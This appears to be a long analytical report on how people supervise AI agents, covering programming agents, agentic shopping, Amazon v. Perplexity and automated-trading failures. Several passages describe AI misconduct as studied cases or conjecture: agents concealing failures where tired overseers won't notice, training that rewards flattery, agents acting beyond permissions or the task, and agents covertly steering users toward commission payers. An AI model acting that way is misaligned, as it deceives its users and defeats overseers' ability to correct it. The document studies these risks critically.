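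Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is currently happening, and people can lose it while an agent works even if their general skill is intact. The nearest measurement is a study by Balepur and colleagues, which Salerno and colleagues summarise in a paper on permissions discussed below. Students who used coding agents did better at completing the initial task but understood the code less well. Similarly, a shop owner who relies on an agent might have well-stocked shelves but not know why the agent ordered those products. However, understanding finished code is only part of situation awareness, and the study concerned students, not experienced supervisors.

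### Anthropic's usage data

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that more experienced users choose this option more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions.

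Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn, meaning the work an agent does between starting and stopping. People with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

Anthropic thinks people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experience makes supervision more selective. A programmer who no longer has to approve every harmless file the agent reads has more attention left for the command that could delete a customer database. People most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

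It's also possible that many experienced users have stopped checking. Users made 17% of the interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% because they had enough help to carry on alone. They could have interrupted for either reason without examining the agent's work. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input however closely they were watching. And users who approve each action can object by refusing a request, while those on auto-approval can only interrupt, so we would expect some rise in interruptions when people switch to auto-approval, whether or not they are vigilant.

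The figures are also averages over many people. The people who auto-approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt, so the same numbers could come from a mix of attentive and inattentive users. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Deciding between the two readings would require knowing how many mistakes the agent made and what share of them users caught at each level of experience, which Anthropic doesn't report.

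Anthropic found that its own staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that people can intervene less without getting worse results. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic's staff probably know more than most users about where the agent fails.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Yan's experiment only partly supports the advice, because requiring approval for every action let a lot through but still blocked more than the other two methods did.

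The data are mostly about software engineering. Claude Code is a programming tool, and when Anthropic looked at how other companies' products used its models, software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of tool calls (the steps in which an agent uses a program or service). E-commerce, finance and sales each made up no more than a few per cent. Counting tool calls somewhat exaggerates software's share because programming takes many small steps, but there is still little evidence on commerce.

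Programmers can also supervise agents more easily, because they can run the code, compare it with the old version and review it before anyone uses it. The shop owner can only test a price on real customers, and if sales fall she won't know whether the cause was the price, a rival's sale or a warm week in November. Anthropic acknowledges that the move from approving to monitoring may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. It found that only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For an agent that deals with buyers and suppliers all day, the share of irreversible actions would probably be larger.

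### How programmers decide what to permit

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked programmers and other software workers what they do when an agent requests permission. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved them by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true number is higher. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

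However, more than three-quarters of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write files, delete them or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This gives some support to Anthropic's reading, since many people at least believe they save their attention for risky cases. But these are self-reports from a sample recruited partly through social media. In the survey, 73% claimed to understand fully what their agents do, whereas almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described partial understanding or none.

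To focus on the risky requests, users also need to be able to see the risk in them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. In 105 of 290 reports about agents and computer files, failures of user review contributed to the problem. In 80 of those 105, users had turned approval off, and in 31 the request didn't explain what would happen. The reports can't show how often review works, because people seldom report accidents they prevented.

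Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code. Most requests may deserve approval, so this rate needn't mean that users are careless. But users have to stay alert for the rare request that they should reject, and the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited suggest that people do this badly.

Even after refusing a request, a user may not know what she has prevented. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. The owner would face the same problem if she rejected an order of heaters from an unfamiliar supplier. She might mean that she distrusts the supplier or that she has enough heaters, and an agent that assumes she distrusts the supplier will order the heaters from someone else.

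Agents can also do more than users intended while staying within their permissions. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too.

Product design explains part of this. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The commercial agents tended to offer either constant permission requests or automatic review by an AI model that users could barely see or adjust. Anthropic's Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. The researchers found no permission settings in ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. Companies change these products often, so the details may already be out of date.

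The academic proposals had different weaknesses. Michael and Roesner checked whether each of the 21 systems demanded little of the user, stated its rules with formal precision and enforced them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None did all three, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner think a system that does all three is technically possible, so some of the burden on users may come from product design rather than from the nature of agents.

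### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues make the stronger claim that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. They build on Bainbridge but add that the machine may learn from its supervisor's decline, which didn't happen in the control rooms she described.

Like her, they begin with lost practice, which they think weakens people's critical judgement as well as their knowledge of the work. People then fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes. People who are tired or out of touch with the work approve things they would once have questioned.

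Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users object. If developers count careless approvals as successes, training will favour whatever gets approved easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans, which makes later supervision harder. Suppose a shop owner approves orders without reading them whenever the agent's explanation is short and confident. An agent trained on approvals from thousands of shopkeepers like her would learn to write short, confident explanations whether or not the orders were sensible.

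There is evidence for the early steps, but it is indirect. In experiments, people learned less when an AI gave them the answers, as with the Turkish pupils and the programmers learning Trio, but the evidence that experienced people lose skill is weaker. Most of the evidence also concerns people who used AI to do a task, whereas Mitchell and colleagues' claim is about people who oversee it. Someone who reads an agent's proposals critically is exercising judgement and so might not lose it. The evidence that people take shortcuts comes from interviews with developers. Approval rates did rise in the study of code reviewers, but the cause is uncertain.

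The feedback loop through training is conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues call it only "potential". They have evidence for a related effect in chatbots. Users prefer and trust models that flatter them, so training on users' preferences can reward flattery. But they don't show that any developer has trained an agent on careless approvals, or that an agent became harder to supervise as a result. They also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. They see this as a problem because it weakens human correction, but it would also weaken the feedback loop.

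Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that agents might learn which failures people tend to miss and hide problems among them, but this is more speculative still. Other researchers have observed agents concealing failures, while Mitchell and colleagues infer that an agent could adapt its concealment to a tired supervisor.

### Will people adapt, or need to supervise less?

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues consider to their view is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up.

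The comparison with search engines is weak for the reason they give, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's experienced users did change their habits within months, and if they are catching more of the mistakes that matter, people are adapting. Mitchell and colleagues point to a growing number of users who say they struggle to stay attentive. Those complaints show that supervision is tedious, but people could still be slowly getting better at it.

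Others think better tools, such as clearer explanations and records, can solve the problem of supervision. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and some of their own remedies are tools. But explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust, and people who are tired after a nine-hour shift or have lost their skill will make poor use of them. The case of the 12 people who were more confident in the errors they missed is consistent with this argument. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarises further support from a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them.

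Tools can help by reducing the number of bad actions that reach the user, even if she gets no better at spotting them. A spending limit that the software always enforces doesn't need her attention, provided she has set it sensibly.

The remaining objection is that better-aligned agents, whose behaviour more reliably matches what people want, will need less supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet built agents good enough to work unsupervised, and that training on people's preferences won't produce them if those people have stopped paying attention. Passi and Singh, whose paper shares an author with that one, add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one because its users grow complacent.

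An owner can be better off with a more reliable agent even if she stops checking its work. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 actions and she catches 60, so that 40 get through. If a better agent makes only one mistake in 10,000 actions, fewer get through even if she never catches it. Whether she can safely stop checking then depends on how bad that one mistake is. Pricing a kettle £3 too low would do little harm, but ordering two thousand heaters in March could do a lot, and after 9,999 good decisions she is unlikely to be watching when the agent places the order.

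## What changes when agents buy and sell for people on platforms?

By the Christmas season of 2026, shoppers could let an AI agent pay for goods as well as look for them. OpenAI had launched a wallet for ChatGPT to encourage agent purchases through retailers' checkouts, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). Google had begun offering checkout in Canada inside its Gemini assistant and its AI search. Walmart let customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its store.

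Researchers have hardly begun to study how these services affect the people who use them. The evidence comes mostly from surveys, economic arguments and one long lawsuit, and almost none of it measures skill.

### How far people delegate

In one survey, 66% of respondents trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. UK regulators cite that survey in a report that the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises in *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). In another survey, by the identity-software company Okta, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 41% said they wouldn't do so at all. Among early adopters, 62% said they were likely to.

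The 11% and 31% figures come from different questions, one about trust and the other about likely behaviour, so they don't show that attitudes have changed. Both also reflect stated intentions, which may change with experience. Many programmers who began by approving each of Claude Code's actions later switched to automatic approval, and shoppers could do the same after a few dozen purchases without trouble.

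Another survey in the regulators' report found that 60% of consumers would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. That would put strong pressure on agents to be accurate if shoppers noticed the mistakes. They will notice a shoe in the wrong size, but they probably won't notice that another shop had the right shoe for £6 less.

A spending cap limits the damage from a bad purchase but doesn't make the purchase any better. An agent with a $100 limit can obey it and still pay $95 for a kettle that another shop sells for $60.

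AI already influences purchases that people complete themselves. According to Adobe figures cited by Digiday, visitors who reached US shopping sites from AI tools in September 2026 were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors. In August 2025, they were 9% less likely. The figures don't show whether the tools became better at matching people with products, whether they became better at persuading them, or whether people who were already close to buying started using AI.

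Sales forecasts are less useful. Digiday cites forecasts from the research firm eMarketer that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion in 2030. Sales would have to grow more than a thousandfold between 2028 and 2030. If all three figures were in the same unit, sales would grow by about 11% a year, so at least one of the units is probably a misprint.

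### Do shoppers and sellers lose skill?

Good shoppers know roughly what things should cost, which reviews to distrust and which features they will never use. Nobody seems to have measured whether people lose this knowledge by shopping through agents. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predict that people who rely on agents for everyday purchases will have fewer chances to check products for themselves. This is plausible, since the accountants who let software do their routine work forgot parts of it. But Kapoor and colleagues are arguing for a policy and do not test the prediction.

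Bartholomew and Becher, two law professors, are more concerned about other losses, such as the pleasure of looking forward to a purchase and the chance to express one's values through it. Someone who chooses a heater because its maker treats workers well is making a moral judgement, and an agent given only her budget can't make it for her. Bartholomew and Becher describe a study in which people booking trips learned that their choices could be predicted, and then deliberately chose options that didn't match their stated preferences. So some people will accept a worse trip to feel that they chose it themselves. This is evidence about the wish for independence, not the ability to shop well.

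For many purchases, people may have little skill to lose. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity* that a typical buyer looks for a home about once a decade, while the professionals she deals with handle home purchases every day. An agent that draws on experience from millions of transactions could give her knowledge she would never have acquired alone. People buy groceries regularly, so they have more skill to lose there, but a poor choice of pasta sauce does them little harm.

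The shop owner is worse off than either kind of shopper because she orders heaters and torches often enough to have become good at it, and in large enough quantities for a mistake to hurt.

Nobody seems to have measured skill loss among sellers who use automatic pricing either. Most research on pricing software examines its effect on prices. For example, *Autonomous AI agents in digital markets* (Kydyrbayeva, Shomshekova and colleagues, 2026) simulated four kinds of market without human participants. In the market labelled "human-supervised", software could change its prices only within set bounds.

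Each simulated seller kept a table of the profit it expected from each possible price, given its rivals' prices in the previous round. After every round it updated the entry for the price it had just used, weighting the new evidence at 12.5% and its old estimate at 87.5%. The sellers also chose some prices at random to discover options they hadn't tried. Kydyrbayeva and colleagues conclude that market transparency and platform oversight affected the outcome far more than the software's autonomy did.

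The simulations' settings make this conclusion hard to rely on. The chance of choosing a random price started at 100% and was multiplied by 0.99999 after each round, and the simulations ran for at most 1,000 rounds. Since 0.99999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.99, the sellers would still have been choosing at random about 99% of the time at the end, and would hardly have begun to use what they had learned.

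Kydyrbayeva and colleagues also summarise a laboratory study by Normann and Sternberg in which people competed with pricing algorithms. The algorithms' presence changed how people competed and what they charged. Neither study shows how well sellers price by hand after years of relying on such software.

### Do advertisers and freelancers lose skill?

In an automated advertising campaign, the advertiser gives a platform a budget and a goal, and the platform's software decides who sees the ad, where and at what price. If the shop owner advertises her camping stoves this way, she no longer learns which customers respond to which picture. Nobody seems to have tested whether advertisers who do this get worse at planning campaigns themselves.

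Agents may also make it harder for advertisers to judge results. Advertisers commonly pay for views and clicks, and Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent browsing for a customer can "see" and click on an advertisement too. A campaign that seems to have attracted a thousand people might have attracted only four hundred, plus six hundred agents, and an experienced advertiser could misread the results as easily as a beginner.

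Advertisers are also taking on new work. In a Gartner survey cited by Digiday, 61% of senior marketing leaders had adapted their content to make it easier for machines to interpret, and 42% were monitoring and correcting false statements about their brands in AI output. Some of this may be the "reskilling" that Braverman's critics said he neglected, but the survey did not measure how well marketing departments do this work.

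More is known about freelancers, because they work through platforms that record their contracts. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied contracts on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelance work. They converted the text of workers' profiles into numbers, then measured how well the profiles and the workers' hourly rates each predicted demand from clients. They compared how these measures changed around the release of ChatGPT in jobs that were more and less exposed to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the extra change in the more exposed jobs to ChatGPT, assuming both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

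In the more exposed jobs, clients came to care less about the skills and experience shown in workers' profiles and more about price. They may think a cheaper freelancer with ChatGPT can do the work of an expensive one, or they may have stopped trusting profiles because ChatGPT can write an impressive one for anybody. Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem with job applications, where customised cover letters that take little effort to produce can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. If this happened on Upwork, skill may still matter as much as ever to the quality of the work, but clients can't recognise it in advance.

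Under either explanation, Siddiq and Zhang measured what clients look for when they hire, so a translator whose experience no longer wins her contracts may still translate as well as before.

For *Human agency and deliberate reassertion in the age of generative AI*, Andraschko and Weritz (2026) surveyed 232 platform workers in the UK about using generative AI for work. They link four pressures in the workers' environment to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. They also link this discomfort to workers' sense of agency and to "deliberate reassertion", in which workers consciously take back control.

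Andraschko and Weritz's survey gives some reason to think that not all workers passively become dependent on AI. A copywriter who feels uneasy about AI, for example, might go back to writing her own first drafts, which would give her the practice that protects skill. The survey didn't test workers' output, so it can't show whether those who take back control write better. Yan's experiment also suggested that feeling in control is weak evidence of having control.

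### Shadow principals

The shop owner is her agent's principal, but the agent may also serve others. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, discuss "shadow principals": the developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may put ahead of its user's without her knowledge.

Economists have long studied what happens when one person acts for another who can't fully monitor them. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a slightly higher price. The seller at least knows that the estate agent earns a commission and can allow for it. With an AI agent, the user may not know who else has an interest in its choices.

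These interests can affect the agent through its developer, which decides which behaviour to reward in training, and through a platform, which decides which offers the agent can retrieve. Stocker and Lehr also expect companies to move some of their advertising budgets from websites to AI developers, which would give the developers a reason to favour those companies. Most users can't inspect or change any of this, because commercial AI models usually let them do little more than write instructions.

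Suppose the shop owner asks her agent to find 400 heaters that meet the safety standard and can arrive by Friday. It orders them at £31 each from a supplier that pays the agent's developer a commission. Another supplier, which pays no commission, had the same heater at £28. The heaters arrive on time and work, and everything in the agent's report is true, but she has paid £1,200 too much.

She can discover this only by learning of an offer she never saw. When she did her own buying, she would have come across the £28 heater while looking for something else, or remembered what she had paid the year before. A user who no longer compares offers loses the information that would reveal steering, and after a few years she may also lose the sense that £31 is a bit high. This loss of skill makes the loss of control harder to notice.

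On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the agent fails the tracking condition because it responds to the developer's reasons for wanting a commission rather than the owner's reasons for wanting cheap heaters.

There is little evidence about how often agents do this. Stocker and Lehr analyze incentives but don't count cases. Bartholomew and Becher cite companies' own sales claims, such as Mastercard's report that its shopping assistant turns 15% to 20% more browsers into buyers than a traditional search. The assistant might be pushing people into buying, but it might equally be finding what they want. Bartholomew and Becher also cite research showing that such systems can increase spending and make customers less likely to return products. Fewer returns would usually be a good sign, so it is even harder to tell from sales figures whether an assistant is steering customers or helping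 them.

Shopping through an agent should be compared with shopping on platforms as they are now, where sponsored listings and page layouts already steer people toward the choices that are profitable for the platform. Shahidi and colleagues expect capable agents to be much less susceptible to such nudges and to exaggerated advertising. An agent that ignored every sponsored listing but took a small hidden commission might still leave its user with more money than if she had shopped for herself, though she wouldn't know she was better off.

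Sellers can also try to influence an agent without paying anyone. In the Gartner survey, 39% of marketing leaders had tailored product information, prices or offers to decisions by machines and agents. Much of this is harmless, such as stating a heater's wattage in a format that software can read. But Shahidi and colleagues worry that sellers could learn an agent's decision rules and exploit them, as some websites do with search engines. The agent could then steer its users toward a seller even if its developer had no commercial ties to that seller.

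One shopper can't easily detect any of this, but an outside tester could send the same request through several agents, vary only whether a supplier pays commission, and see whether the choice changes. Stocker and Lehr argue that governing these agents will depend on this kind of measurement, because users and regulators can't correct a bias that nobody has detected.

### When agents bargain

Steering would be harder to detect if agents also negotiated prices. The shop owner can compare posted prices, even if she rarely does. Stocker and Lehr describe a possible move towards "market of one" transactions, in which the buyer's and seller's agents settle a price for that customer alone.

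Agents bargain differently from people because they don't get tired or bored. Shahidi and colleagues say that an agent could start negotiating for a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and keep many negotiations going at once. Computing costs, rather than a person's patience, limit how much it can negotiate. A renter with an agent would have a clear advantage over a landlord who answers his own messages.

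The advantage of having an agent could disappear when both sides have one, and the side with the better agent might win. If agents perform better with more computing power, Shahidi and colleagues expect their price to rise with the stakes, though they think the returns will eventually diminish. Stocker and Lehr worry about an arms race in which people who can afford better agents get better deals. A small shop negotiating with a national supplier would probably have the weaker agent.

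The supplier's agent can also charge more if the owner's agent reveals that she will run out of torches on Friday. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to hold back some facts for this reason, but an agent also has to reveal enough of its user's preferences to get a suitable offer. The owner would need to know a good deal about bargaining to tell whether her agent had revealed too much or too little.

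Shahidi and colleagues cite research in which agents already shop and negotiate, though imperfectly, and a study in which job seekers interviewed by AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by human employers. A job applicant at least learns whether she got the job. But if the owner's agent closes a deal at £29, the owner knows only that it didn't pay £31. A stronger agent might have got £26, but her records wouldn't show that.

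She might therefore be more satisfied with a worse deal. If the supplier's agent opens at £40 and comes down to £31, the agent's report will show a saving of £9 per heater. If the supplier's agent opens at £29 and refuses to go lower, the report will show no saving, although she has paid less.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

An agent can only compare offers it can reach, and platforms want to decide which agents reach theirs. The main legal test so far concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders when the user tells it to.

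According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not be allowed to use its store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (the label a browser uses to identify itself to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar Californian law. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant's requests looked like ordinary browsing, that it broke Amazon's terms of service, that Perplexity had ignored repeated demands to stop, and that private account information went to Perplexity's servers. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have barred the assistant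 from Amazon while the case continued. She found that Perplexity had probably entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, even though the customers had agreed. Perplexity appealed, and temporary stays kept the order from taking effect.

Civil-liberties groups took Perplexity's side. In the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), EFF, Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI urged the appeals court to reverse the order. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union filed another brief against Amazon's broad reading of the two laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

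On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer. The court described the assistant as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and held that the user was the person who accessed Amazon's computers.

The court based this on how Comet works, as described in Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026). The user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law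 in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction against Perplexity's assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling against Amazon in place on 10 September.

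The ruling settles much less about control than the phrase "a tool, not a person" might suggest. The court asked who accesses a computer under a hacking law, and did not need to consider whether the user understands what the tool is doing. It said the assistant relies on direction from the user and on instructions from Perplexity's servers, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A shadow principal could influence a purchase through the server instructions. The user can therefore be the person who legally accesses Amazon while someone else largely decides what she finds there.

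The case is also unfinished. The court limited its decision to the evidence it had, and Amazon can still bring other claims, such as breach of contract. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that by 21 September Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, that a judge had dismissed parts of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

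The ruling also does not oblige Amazon to admit agents. It removed one legal means of keeping them out, but Amazon can still block them technically, as it did with Muse.

### Should users bring their own agents?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring to a platform from those the platform provides, which they call "bowling-shoe" agents, after the shoes bowling alleys lend their customers. The paper discloses that one of its five authors, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon.

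| | Agent the user brings | Agent the platform provides |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interests it serves | More likely to follow the user's preferences | May favour the platform's own products or partners |
| Where it can shop | Compares offers across platforms | Usually works best on one platform |
| Access to data and tools | Platforms may slow it down or restrict it | Has the platform's own data and features |
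| Effort for the user | Takes money and time to set up and maintain | Ready to use |
| Changing platforms | Moves with the user | Hard to take elsewhere |

Kapoor and colleagues argue for the first kind, "agent advocates" that act only for the user and run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where she can see what they do. Such an agent could check whether a marketplace favours its own products and, if so, take the user's business elsewhere. But Kapoor and colleagues expect the platforms' agents to win by default, because the platforms already have the customers, the data and billions of dollars invested in AI. An agent that has learned a customer's habits over several years would also be much harder to leave than a website.

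Comet falls between the two kinds. Its users choose it, and it can shop on a site that Perplexity doesn't own, so it fits Shahidi and colleagues' description of an agent the user brings. But its instructions come from a company's servers, an arrangement that Kapoor and colleagues' proposal is designed to avoid. Using another company's agent may just replace Amazon's influence with Perplexity's.

Platforms have legitimate reasons to exclude outside agents. If an assistant sends screenshots of an Amazon customer's account to another company, they may show her address and past orders, and she may blame Amazon if that information leaks. Agents also create traffic that websites have to pay for. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, now lets those sites charge AI agents for visiting. Cheap automated accounts could also worsen fake listings and fraudulent payments, which are already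 serious problems in online shopping.

Amazon also has a selfish reason to keep agents out, because those that skip sponsored listings threaten some of its advertising income. It earned $20 billion from advertising services in the third quarter of 2026, alongside $68.5 billion from its online stores and $46.5 billion from services to other sellers, according to Enders Analysis figures that Digiday cites. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. That may well be part of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a real security problem.

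Security concerns alone would justify requiring agents to identify themselves and limiting what they may do. They are a weaker argument for excluding all agents, especially if the platform offers its own agent with the same powers. But a platform can use an agent's identification to block it, which gives developers a reason to hide their agents. Amazon's wish to block Perplexity's assistant gave Perplexity a reason not to label it, and that refusal made Amazon's complaint about covert access more convincing.

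Somebody also has to pay for a loyal agent. Shahidi and colleagues think that many agents may end up free and supported by advertising, like search engines. If a user brought one of those agents to Amazon, it would also serve advertisers. A subscription would remove that conflict, but people with less money might be left with the ad-supported agents.

On balance, there is a good case for letting users bring their own agents, mainly because they can then compare results. If a shop owner asks both Amazon's agent and an independent one for heaters, and they return prices of £31 and £28, she sees a £3 difference that she would have missed by asking only one. This works only if she asks both and the two don't share the same commercial partners.

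A loyal agent would leave a buyer just as out of practice at buying heaters as a disloyal one. Stocker and Lehr call it a paradox that the better an agent serves its user, the more she depends on it and the more exposed she is if it stops serving her well. If the agent's developer is sold or begins to accept commissions in the fourth year of good service, the buyer may not have looked at a supplier's price list since the first year.

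## What does automated trading show about human control?

Shoppers have only recently begun to let software buy things for them, but banks, brokers and investment funds have used software to trade for decades. When trading systems go badly wrong, regulators can demand the records and publish what happened, sometimes to the second. The regulators' reports describe the people in charge of trading software in far more detail than anyone has described the people in charge of shopping agents.

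The reports are case studies of failures, so they can show how people lost control of a system but not how often that happens. Nobody tested the traders' skills before and after they started relying on automation.

Much of the software was also simpler than an AI agent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has explained that an execution algorithm splits a large order into many small ones and sends them to the market according to targets its user sets in advance, often with no further human involvement. How well it works therefore depends heavily on whether those targets are sensible.

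### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

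Prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis, and from about 1 p.m. the New York Stock Exchange's software was pausing trading in individual shares unusually often. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index.

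The company's execution algorithm was set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts and soon began to sell them, eventually trading them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster, although few buyers wanted to keep what it was selling. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a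 half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers came back and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, as designed, so that staff could assess the situation. The staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges might later cancel trades and whether their systems could cope. Some feared a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. Others switched to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. These firms had staff who could trade by hand, but too few of them to handle that volume.

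Each firm paused out of caution, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade, and some shares sold for a penny. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., once people had checked their data.

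The cause remains in dispute, and the crash could have happened without any software malfunctioning. Many people blamed the fund company Waddell & Reed, which the official report did not name. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company says its trades made up only 1% of the day's E-Mini volume and that the price rallied while it was trading. But a share of the whole day's volume is weak evidence about the 13 minutes before the low, when the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the previous three days.

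### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, filled orders by sending smaller ones to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. A technician missed one, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The missed server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used to count the shares traded for each order and stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power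 Peg on, so orders meant for the new code would start Power Peg on the missed server.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened an hour and a half later, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Anyone who opened one would still have had to recognise the name of a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

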